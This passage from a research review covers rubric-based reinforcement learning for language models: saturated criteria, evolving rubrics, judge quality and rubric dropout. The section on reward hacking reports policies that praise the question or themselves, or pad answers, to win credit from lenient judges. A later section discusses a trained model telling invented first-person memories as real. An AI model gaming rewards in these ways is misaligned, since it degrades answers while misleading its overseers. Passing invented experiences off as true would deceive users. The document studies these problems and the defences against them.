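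The rubrics' accuracy changed roughly as the theory would suggest. For pairs of strong answers, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before refinement, 42.2% after refinement with one good pair, and 45.8% after refinement with one great pair. For pairs of weaker answers, agreement stayed between 66% and 70%. These figures count ties as errors, so the low accuracy on strong answers partly reflects rubrics that gave both answers the same score. Accuracy doesn't fully explain how good the policies were, because using varied models produced the best policies even though it slightly lowered accuracy on strong answers, from 49.2% to 47.9%.

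These results are evidence against a strict reading of Liu and Wang's argument, since criteria from sample answers improved training in all three areas. But the researchers started with a rubric written from the prompt and then refined it, so the rubric could already include basic requirements before the comparison began. RubricHub's difficulty evolution also adds criteria to an existing rubric. The risk is greater for creative writing, because two excellent stories may differ in ways unrelated to which is better.

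### Criteria that describe mistakes

Rubrics can also list mistakes to avoid, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, leaving out these pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make. Confusing wording may also have contributed, since under their instructions for medical rubrics, many pitfalls begin with "Does not mention".

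In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's errors. On LLMEval-Med, the other medical test, the score fell only from 75.3 to 74.2. Elsewhere, the paper reports an LLMEval-Med score of 79.5, rather than 75.3, for what appears to be the same model without negative criteria, so a difference of one point means little.

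A short calculation supports looking at the judge or the content of the criteria. Let $b$ be 1 if an answer contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting $w$ points for the mistake is almost the same as adding $w$ points for avoiding it:

$$-wb = w(1-b) - w$$

A penalty of $w$ for making a mistake and a reward of $w$ for avoiding it differ only by the constant $w$, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. So with a perfect judge, it makes no difference whether a criterion is a penalty or a reward. Any harm has to come from the judge misreading the criterion or from the criterion describing the wrong mistake.

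The script-writing experiment in *RARE* avoided both problems and got the opposite result. A model found flaws in the policy's current scripts and wrote criteria that gave full credit when a flaw was absent and less credit the worse it was. Training with these criteria raised the average script score by 3.8 points over fixed rubrics, while criteria for desirable qualities raised it by 2.0. Criteria about mistakes can therefore work well if the policy makes those mistakes and the judge can easily tell which way to score them. Such criteria can also penalize a plot twist that makes no sense without prescribing how to fix it, which leaves room for different good stories.

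### Why good criteria stop working

A well-written criterion can still lose its value during training. Once every eulogy addresses the mourners, for example, a criterion that requires this no longer affects the update. Tian, Xu and colleagues call a criterion saturated when all the current rollouts for a prompt get full credit on it. They recorded more and more of the original criteria becoming saturated as training went on. *Chasing the Tail* describes the same difficulty, since an improving policy produces more of the strong answers that a rubric struggles to separate.

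Their method checks for saturation each time the policy writes eight scripts for a request. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and replaces up to three saturated criteria with new ones. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria, and the new scores count in the current update. The method keeps criteria that every script fails, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

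In one example, all eight scripts included the required elements of a ghost story and so received full credit. The new criterion gave credit for an ending that explained the earlier events, and the scores differed again. One script received no credit because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure but didn't explain the supernatural events. Two scripts with incomplete explanations received partial credit, and one whose ending explained the earlier clues kept full credit.

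With fixed rubrics for each request, the policy averaged 72.0, up from 63.7 before training. Replacing saturated criteria with flaw-based ones raised the average to 75.8. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which could favor the method. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from the policy trained with changing rubrics. When five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts, the majority favored the changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the fixed ones in 13. The gain was much smaller on WritingBench, where the score rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 in a single training run.

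Removing a saturated criterion also removes the reward for meeting it, so the policy might start failing it again. This happened to a limited extent, and about 90% of new scripts still got full credit on the replaced criteria at the end of training. A 10% failure rate might be acceptable for plot requirements but not for a criterion against inventing facts, so a developer could exempt such a criterion from replacement.

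Updating rubrics during training does not always help. Tian, Xu and colleagues adapted two earlier methods for doing this. Both methods, with average scores of 70.4 and 71.6, did slightly worse than the matching fixed rubrics. Unlike *RARE*, they can change or drop criteria that still distinguish between scripts.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) rewords unclear criteria during medical training and gives more weight to the types of criterion that the policy fails most often. To test whether the benefit comes from ending up with a better rubric or from changing it along the way, Fan and Yoon trained the original model again from the beginning, using the final rubric without further changes.

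| Training | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | MMOral-OPG, dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubric updated during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric alone recovered only 5.0% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on MMOral-OPG. Fan and Yoon suggest that requirements emphasized late in training give a different signal when applied at the start. For example, shifting weight to a eulogy's rhythm makes sense once a policy has learned to get the facts right, but would be wrong while it still invents details of the person's life.

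Even more surprisingly, training with the rubric that was meant to be an improvement produced lower scores on both tests than Fan and Yoon's ordinary GRPO runs, which used a fixed rubric and judge and scored 10.56 and 23.18. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the tests cover only medicine.

*RARE* includes a more controlled test of a single rubric update. For each type of video, the researchers continued training two copies of one partly trained policy, one with the old shared rubric and one with a revised version. The copies trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. The advantage is small, but both copies saw the same data in the same order, so the rubric was the only intended difference. If the best criteria depend on what the policy can already do, a released rubric bank may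 be less useful to other developers than to the team that built it, especially if their models start out much stronger or weaker.

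## How models exploit rubrics, and the defences

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without improving the answers. With a rubric, this can happen because the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because answers meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Researchers have documented both problems, mostly in medicine and science.

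### Answers that praise the question or themselves

Huang and colleagues encountered reward hacking early in Rubicon's training, in runs that covered only a few capabilities. The policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and sudden jumps in the reward made further training useless. The researchers examined the rollouts with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and built a filter against two of them: opening an answer by complimenting the user's question, and including comments on the answer's own merits, such as a note that it is well structured and comprehensive. Presumably the judge treated such notes as evidence of quality.

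The filter is a set of step-by-step instructions for a language model, which first checks whether the answer's opening sentence praises the question. "This is a great question" counts, but calling artificial intelligence an interesting field does not. The model then looks for praise of the answer, for example in a separate note or a bold label. An answer with either kind of praise gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. The model can misread an answer, although Huang and colleagues call the filter deterministic. The filter would also miss praise of the question in the second sentence.

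They used the filter in all later stages and report that it prevented the jumps in reward and allowed longer training. They give no figures and describe no comparable run without the filter, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied self-praise by training a 4-billion-parameter model on health prompts in two separate runs. One used an ordinary rubric score, and the other added a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that praised itself. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. On WritingBench, which tests writing tasks not used in either run, its score fell from 4.5 to 4.1 after ordinary training and to 3.3 after training with the bonus.

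Self-praise took hold only after about 460 steps on health prompts and 478 on instruction-following prompts, whereas a bonus for particular words took effect after 91 and 116 steps respectively. In the first 60 steps, self-praising answers were less likely to do the task well, so ordinary rubric scores probably discouraged self-praise at first. A short training run can therefore show no exploitation even when the judge has an exploitable weakness. Rubicon's policy learned its exploits sooner, perhaps because compliments fit more naturally into empathetic answers.

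The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking by comparing early and late answers. They tested it with two underlying models. Both versions found the start in all six runs where hacking occurred, the better one to within six steps of the reference range and the other to within 15. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had a single planted weakness, whereas a real judge may have several.

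### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured hacking without planting a weakness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. They compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same answers and criteria but played no part in the reward.

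Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. Suppose a eulogy gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the second credit. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

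| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine | Exploitation rate, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in medicine with the weak judge, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

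The final 65% covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the policy's reward was undeserved. Mistakes will make up a larger share of new credit once real improvements become rare. The policy's medical reward, as scored by the panel, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Hacking therefore wasted the later training and reversed a small part of the earlier gain.

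Some of the 15–21% with the strong judge may be due to errors by the panel. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts on other answers with those of medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the measure more conservative, but it doesn't remove mistakes they share.

The researchers had a model describe each rejected credit and sort the 53,447 cases. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common:

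- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. It might credit a eulogy for retelling a memory when the criterion also required the speech to explain why the memory mattered.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. It might infer that a daughter forgave her mother, although the speech never mentions forgiveness.
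- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but less exact, such as a general remark about kindness in place of the mother's work as a nurse.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the share in each group was nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria so that each checks one thing should prevent many of the mistakes in the first group. RubricHub's guidelines already include this rule, though, so stating it isn't enough.

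Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unaided what the rubric describes. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, close to the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the training reward gave no sign of the peak.

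### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

A better judge cannot penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the untrained model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

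| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters. The rubrics encourage this, because 90.2% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% rewards it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the policy's score rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria for containing something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria for being correct or leaving something out.

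The answers contained more false statements mainly because they made more statements overall. As the policy met more of a prompt's criteria, the number of false statements tended to rise, but the proportion of statements that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness, pay special attention to accuracy, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions favor the untrained model's style. They seem sensible for medical advice, but judges told to value thoroughness might have chosen differently.

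The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. When most judges agreed on a winner both with and without the rubric, the judges without it chose the untrained model 57% of the time. That model's advantage in the overall rating was only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 above. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those can't have changed how the policy wrote, because it had trained on RubricHub. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew less on these prompts, to about 1.7 times their original length.

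*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline in medical advice, but it also used RubricHub, so the two studies don't show that every rubric bank has this problem. Fixing the problem requires changing the reward itself, as ProRubric and veto rules do.

### When a cheap judge is good enough

The stronger judge was clearly worth having in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about inexpensive judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on health, law and finance prompts with up to 12 different judges, and three frontier models scored the results. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter policy's scores on hard HealthBench prompts. Agreement is the judge's F1 score against the frontier models' verdicts on a fixed set of answers, where 1 is perfect.

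| Training judge | Agreement | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

As a judge, Gemma 4 26B tied for the best result, although several other judges agreed better with the frontier models. Grading 1,000 health tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 in a more careful setting. Across the three domains, policies trained with it scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge. But the researchers picked it after seeing the results. Training with Qwen3 8B, which had the same agreement score, ruined the policy, and they could not establish why.

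A judge's agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide to how easily a policy will exploit it, because a judge's mistake matters only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. In the mathematics experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the starting policy produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product spread first in all 12 main runs where hacking occurred.

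The two papers on rubric judges disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is one of the inexpensive candidates in the other paper, and their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is not among that paper's 12 candidates. Both papers also find that a very weak judge does harm. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's score on the hard health prompts fell from 0.08 to 0.03.

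Training length probably explains more of the difference. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on health prompts and 50 on law and finance, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for about 475 steps, with a roughly similar number of prompts per step. The HealthBench scores from Mahmoud and colleagues show what they would have seen if they had stopped earlier.

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
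|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

At step 100, the weak judge's policy was only about 1 point behind. By step 450, it was 3.9 points behind and getting worse. A researcher who stopped after 100 steps could reasonably have concluded that the cheaper judge was good enough.

The papers also measure success differently. Plesner and colleagues use frontier models to score answers against the rubric, so their evaluation cannot detect answers that meet its criteria but get worse in other ways. The researchers did not test specifically for reward hacking. In their law and finance runs, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just below the 5,000-token limit, and in one run the limit cut off 96% of answers. The extra length could be useful detail or the kind of padding that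 Mahmoud and colleagues found. A cheap judge therefore seems a reasonable choice for a short run, but a longer run needs regular checks by a stronger judge, including some without the rubric.

### Hiding some of the criteria

When a prompt recurs during training, its criteria stay the same, so a trick that satisfies one of them keeps earning reward. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric, typically 30% or 50% of its criteria, at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt share the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their rewards with each other. At least three criteria always remain, and testing uses the full rubric.

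Suppose eulogy A leads its group by 6 points because of a single criterion, while eulogy B leads by 6 because it gains 1 point on each of six criteria. If a criterion contributes $c_k$ points to a lead and the method drops it with probability $f$, independently of the others, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k c_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2$$

At $f=0.5$, both eulogies lead by 3 points on average. But the standard deviation is 3 for A and only about 1.2 for B, so the policy gets a much noisier signal from A, which depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. The equal averages also suggest a limit to dropout, which makes a trick less reliable but still leaves it rewarded on average.

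Policies were trained on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also scored the policies' answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores.

| Policy and test | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
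| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout had little effect on the best score a policy reached but slowed the decline that followed. On ResearchQA, the larger policy's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak, around step 200, would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot regularly check the policy with a stronger judge, or who needs to keep training for another reason.

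Most of the results come from single runs and may not be reliable, since the one repeated setting gave different scores. With 50% dropout, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2 on the medical test in its first run but 23.1 in its second, almost the same as the 23.2 without dropout. The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric has three versions of one criterion, independent 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the comparisons they report. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting where each method was run twice, and it counts only the later runs. Averaged over both runs,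 the gain is about 0.9 points.

Dropping too many criteria also does harm. With 60% of the criteria missing, the medical score was 0.5 points lower than with no dropout. If a rubric has only one criterion against invented facts, 50% dropout would let a false naval career go unpunished in half the training steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but have not tested this.

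Other defences change the criteria themselves. Updating rubrics during training can replace criteria that are no longer useful, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins. Such repairs could work alongside dropout, which does not change the wording of the criteria.

### Whether a large bank protects itself

A policy can learn to exploit rubrics even when it trains on thousands of different ones, which no single trick would seem able to satisfy. Rubicon's trouble with reward hacking began in runs with few capabilities, but the policy Yang and colleagues trained on RubricHub's science data also learned to exploit its rubrics. That data had 29,418 prompts, each with its own rubric of about 27 criteria, or nearly 800,000 criteria in total.

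Models can exploit rubric banks partly because many rubrics repeat the same general requirements, such as clear language or good organization. A tidy bulleted summary can earn credit for organization on every prompt, whatever its content. Late in training, the policy without dropout wrote mostly templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Different criteria may also reward the same behavior. If one medical rubric requires a list of symptoms and another requires a list of drug interactions, a policy can score better on both by adding more material.

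A large bank also usually has one judge. If that judge accepts partial answers to compound criteria, the policy can exploit the same weakness across 10,000 rubrics. Variety among the rubrics should still help against tricks that depend on a particular wording, such as inserting one required word. How much it helps is unknown, because no experiment has measured hacking while changing only the size of the bank. Huang and colleagues did not rely on this protection, since they added their filter to every later stage.

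### What is known about subjective tasks

The detailed measurements of hacking in this section come from medicine, science and instruction-following, with a little evidence from law and finance. Huang and colleagues consider creative and empathetic tasks especially vulnerable but publish no hacking rates for them. Wang, Hao and colleagues report a fall in WritingBench scores, which shows that hacking learned on other tasks can damage writing, but this result doesn't show how often hacking arises when a policy trains on stories.

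The evidence on rubric hacking in stories is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues trained on stories with a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily but the stories didn't consistently improve, as one would expect from hacking. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum that damaged medical advice seemed to improve writing. In fiction, padding may be less of a problem than stylistic habits that the judge happens to score highly.

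The exploitation rate would also be harder to interpret for stories. Three strong models can usually agree on whether an answer gives the right dose, but they may disagree about whether a eulogy shows "profound insight". Because the measure counts a credit as undeserved only when all three reject it, such disagreements would lower the rate even if the judge gave credit too freely. If all three models favoured the same mannerism as the judge, the rate would not count the credit given for it. Human readers would have to check a sample of the stories, preferably without seeing the rubric.

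## What rubric training does to stories and conversation

Huang and colleagues print several of Rubicon's answers next to answers from its base model, so readers can compare the two without a judge model. The samples show what Rubicon's developers considered a success, but they are too few and selective to establish how the model usually writes.

### A plain style and an ornate answer

One of the printed rubrics describes a style called Plain Narrative, which should be simple, restrained and quietly resilient. The judge scores the voice, ideas and language. It has instructions to treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure and to mark down clichés about life or hardship.

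The sample prompt is "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The trained model answers with a story of about 320 words titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back". The narrator is trekking alone in the Swiss Alps when the snow gives way underfoot, a gust of wind scatters some snowflakes, and fear turns to awe. The table compares the story with the rubric.

| The rubric's demand | The trained model's answer |
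|---|---|
| Short, plain sentences | 17 sentences with an average of 19 words; only two have fewer than ten |
| Understated emotion | "a primal thrill"; "the fragile, glorious act of living" |
| Insight without lecturing | a closing line about the spirit "that lives in all of us" |
| Value in ordinary life, not romanticized | a solo trek on which the mountain becomes "a companion" |
| Concrete physical detail | boots on frozen gravel, numb fingers, visible breath |
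| No clichés | senses "sharpened to a razor's edge" |

The answer clearly meets only the demand for physical detail. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the resulting style as generally plain and much less "AI-like" or didactic in tone. The base model's reply has shorter sentences, about 12 words on average, but its content is generic: moments such as laughing with friends or finishing a hard project, followed by a request for the user's own story.

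The ornate style may come from a conflict within the rubric bank. Rubicon's general rubric for creative and empathetic answers rewards "linguistic sophistication" and "rhetorical artistry", and a policy could easily carry these over into answers meant to be plain. The judge may also have scored vividness as authenticity. Huang and colleagues don't give the judge's scores for this answer, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

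A second sample, in Chinese, follows the rubric much more closely. Asked whether its parents spoiled it, the trained model describes a father who worked in a textile factory, carried the narrator to school on his back, and later knitted a pair of crooked socks from an old sweater. Most of the feeling comes through the objects, although this story also ends on a polished metaphor. Two samples are too few to tell whether the rubric worked better in Chinese.

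### Role-play or dishonesty

The trained model has never been to the Alps and has no father. In both cases, the base model's responses include this disclaimer before offering general suggestions.

The trained model's answers can reasonably be read as role-play. The questions only make sense when put to someone who has had a life, so a user who asks a chatbot may well want a story. The Alps answer has a title, like a short story. In the Chinese sample, the model writes in its reasoning before the answer that an AI has no real experiences but can make up a lifelike story. People accept invented first-person narrators in novels, and the base model's disclaimer is little use to someone who wants company or a piece of writing.

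The full prompt may also have included more than the printed question. The model's reasoning in the Alps sample refers to a user request for an answer in English, which does not appear in the printed prompt. If the full prompt also included a request for a character or a style, the user would have had good reason to expect fiction.

The answer is arguably dishonest, because the printed question asks about "your life" and doesn't request a story or a character. The answer begins "I remember" and never says that the events are invented. In the Chinese sample, the admission appears only in the reasoning, which many chat products hide or shorten, while the answer mentions a daughter. A lonely user could believe it and confide in the model because of a shared experience that never happened.

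The rubric makes the second reading more serious. It has no criterion for truth, and a judge could easily penalize "I'm an AI" as artificial in tone. The policy would then earn more reward by leaving the statement out. This is probably the stronger argument. The Alps story would be harmless if the user had asked for fiction, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the user wanted fiction or a sincere answer.

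The two readings predict different behavior when a user asks whether the trek really happened. A model playing a role should then drop it. Huang and colleagues publish no such test. A developer could also add a criterion that allows invented memories only if the user asks for a character or the answer makes clear that the character is imagined. A single opening clause could make that clear without changing the rest of the story.

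### Criteria written for each request

Experiments published in 2026 provide better evidence about writing, and some include human ratings. *Writer-R1*, by Zhao and colleagues, has a model work out separate criteria for each writing request in several steps. To test whether these steps matter, the researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics that the same model wrote in one step. The table gives the scores, out of 1, on WritingBench and on its literature and art section.

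| Training | WritingBench | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning with one-step rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning with multi-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

The multi-step rubrics did better at both stages. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, which added only 0.047 with either kind of rubric. It added more in literature and art, 0.13 with the one-step rubrics and 0.07 with the multi-step ones. A model other than the training judge assigned the test scores.

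Part of the trained writer's advantage may come from having the rubric in its prompt, and another experiment supports this. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with no further training, revised its answers using criteria from a small model trained to write rubrics. The revised answers scored 0.864, compared with 0.796 for the same model in the main comparison. Good criteria can apparently improve writing without further training of the model that writes, at least by this benchmark's standards.

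Four experts also scored anonymized answers. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These large gains show that the improvement isn't only a quirk of model judges. However, the experts used the same criteria and scale as the model judges, so they confirmed that the answers met the criteria better, not necessarily that they enjoyed the answers more.

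### One rubric for every story

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses a single rubric for all stories. Six good qualities, such as narrative arc and character depth, are worth up to 100 points in total. Ten kinds of fault, including predictable plots and over-explanation, can subtract up to 151, so a bad story can score below zero.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts that a model had reconstructed from 1,388 published short stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The policy wrote five stories for each prompt, and the published story joined the group as a sixth. Its advantage was

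$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

where $r^*$ is the published story's reward and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 early in training. For example, if the policy's stories average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the published story earns 0.6, its advantage at full strength is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. The update then makes the published story's wording more likely. This gives the policy something better to learn from even when its own stories are all about equally good.

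The table compares this method with simpler training on the same data. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores.

| Training | Story rubric, all lengths | Story rubric, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench's creative-writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 | 59.2 |
| Imitating the published stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.7 |
| Rubric reward only | 49.7 | 37.7 | 69.7 |
| Rubric reward and published stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 70.3 |

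The rubric reward alone produced nearly all the improvement. Adding published stories to the groups helped mainly with very long stories, even though no training story was longer than 4,000 words. Imitation alone made the model write much worse and far more than requested. Each version had only one training run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

Two annotators then rated texts for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written them. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with its base model (95% confidence interval 55–80%) and 51.2% of those with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which is about even. The annotators agreed only modestly (kappa 0.36), and some of the prompts weren't for stories, such as one for the background to a study of supermarket software.

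The annotators praised the trained model's voice and how closely it followed the prompt, but they found its language heavy and "try hard" and noticed details that contradicted each other. The heavy language had already appeared during development, when models trained towards the rubric's good qualities wrote purple prose. The researchers added a penalty for overwrought language, which evidently didn't remove it. The Alps story has the same fault, so ornate prose may be a common result of using a model judge to reward style.

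Penalizing faults also encouraged shorter stories, which could get inflated scores because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find mistakes. The researchers therefore scaled down the reward for stories shorter than requested. In the medical experiments, where most criteria reward an answer for including something, policies learned to write too much. The balance of merits and penalties in a rubric thus seems to affect answer length.

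### Passing an expert's taste to a weaker judge

A developer may have an expert who judges stories well but can't read hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a cheaper judge could use a rubric to apply the expert's standards. Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words and also judged them. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert, so the results reflect one model's taste rather than that of human readers.

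Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton treated this gain as the most that training could achieve and measured how much of it each substitute method recovered. When the small judge had only the expert's general instructions, the policy recovered 8% of the gain before its stories started to get worse by the expert's standard.

To write a better rubric, Claude read ten stories with the expert's and the small judge's assessments of them. It produced 20 versions, and the researchers used the three that brought the judge's scores closest to the expert's. When the expert's score fell, they stopped training, collected new feedback and wrote new rubrics.

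This recovered up to 35% of the gain, or roughly 14 points, nearly all of it from the first set of rubrics. Later sets barely helped because the policy's stories already scored near the top of the small judge's scale. Separate rubrics for each prompt also did little, unlike in *Writer-R1*, though Ye and Benton's rubrics were written from only two to six pieces of feedback per prompt.

Fine-tuning the small judge on the expert's full written assessments worked much better and recovered 80–100% of the gain. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps. The expert's explanations were therefore valuable, but a page of criteria apparently couldn't convey everything in them. Spangher and colleagues' finding that written criteria miss part of people's taste in fiction supports this interpretation. The rubric may instead have been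 adequate, but too hard for an 8-billion-parameter judge to apply.

### Judges that prefer machine-written stories

A judge that can't reliably recognize good writing limits what any rubric can achieve. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three others. Random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked it 66.3% of the time, and several general-purpose reward models did worse than guessing. Most judges were better at recognizing fluent writing than creative writing.

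For about 250 prompts, a person had written one of the stories. Existing judges were much less accurate when the preferred story was human-written and the alternatives were machine-written, so they tended to favor machine-written stories. Xia and colleagues suggest that language models prefer text like their own.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the preferred stories. When all the stories were machine-written, four language models usually voted on the best one and people checked the result. Other language models would agree more easily with those labels than with a preference for a human-written story.

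The judge's bias toward machine-written stories could affect ordinary GRPO even though the policy writes every story in a group. If the judge favors machine-written stories because they are smooth, it will also favor the smoothest rollout in each group. Training would then move the policy away from human writing while the reward went up.

The bias matters more directly when human stories join the group, as in *POLARIS*. If the judge undervalued them, they would get negative advantages, and training would steer the policy away from their style. This apparently didn't happen, since the human stories in the test set averaged 68.7 on the *POLARIS* rubric, compared with 18.5 for the untrained model. Rajendhran and colleagues had based some of the penalties on differences between human and machine writing, which may have countered the bias. The human stories were also by published authors, who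 are stronger competition than the amateur writers in Xia and colleagues' test.

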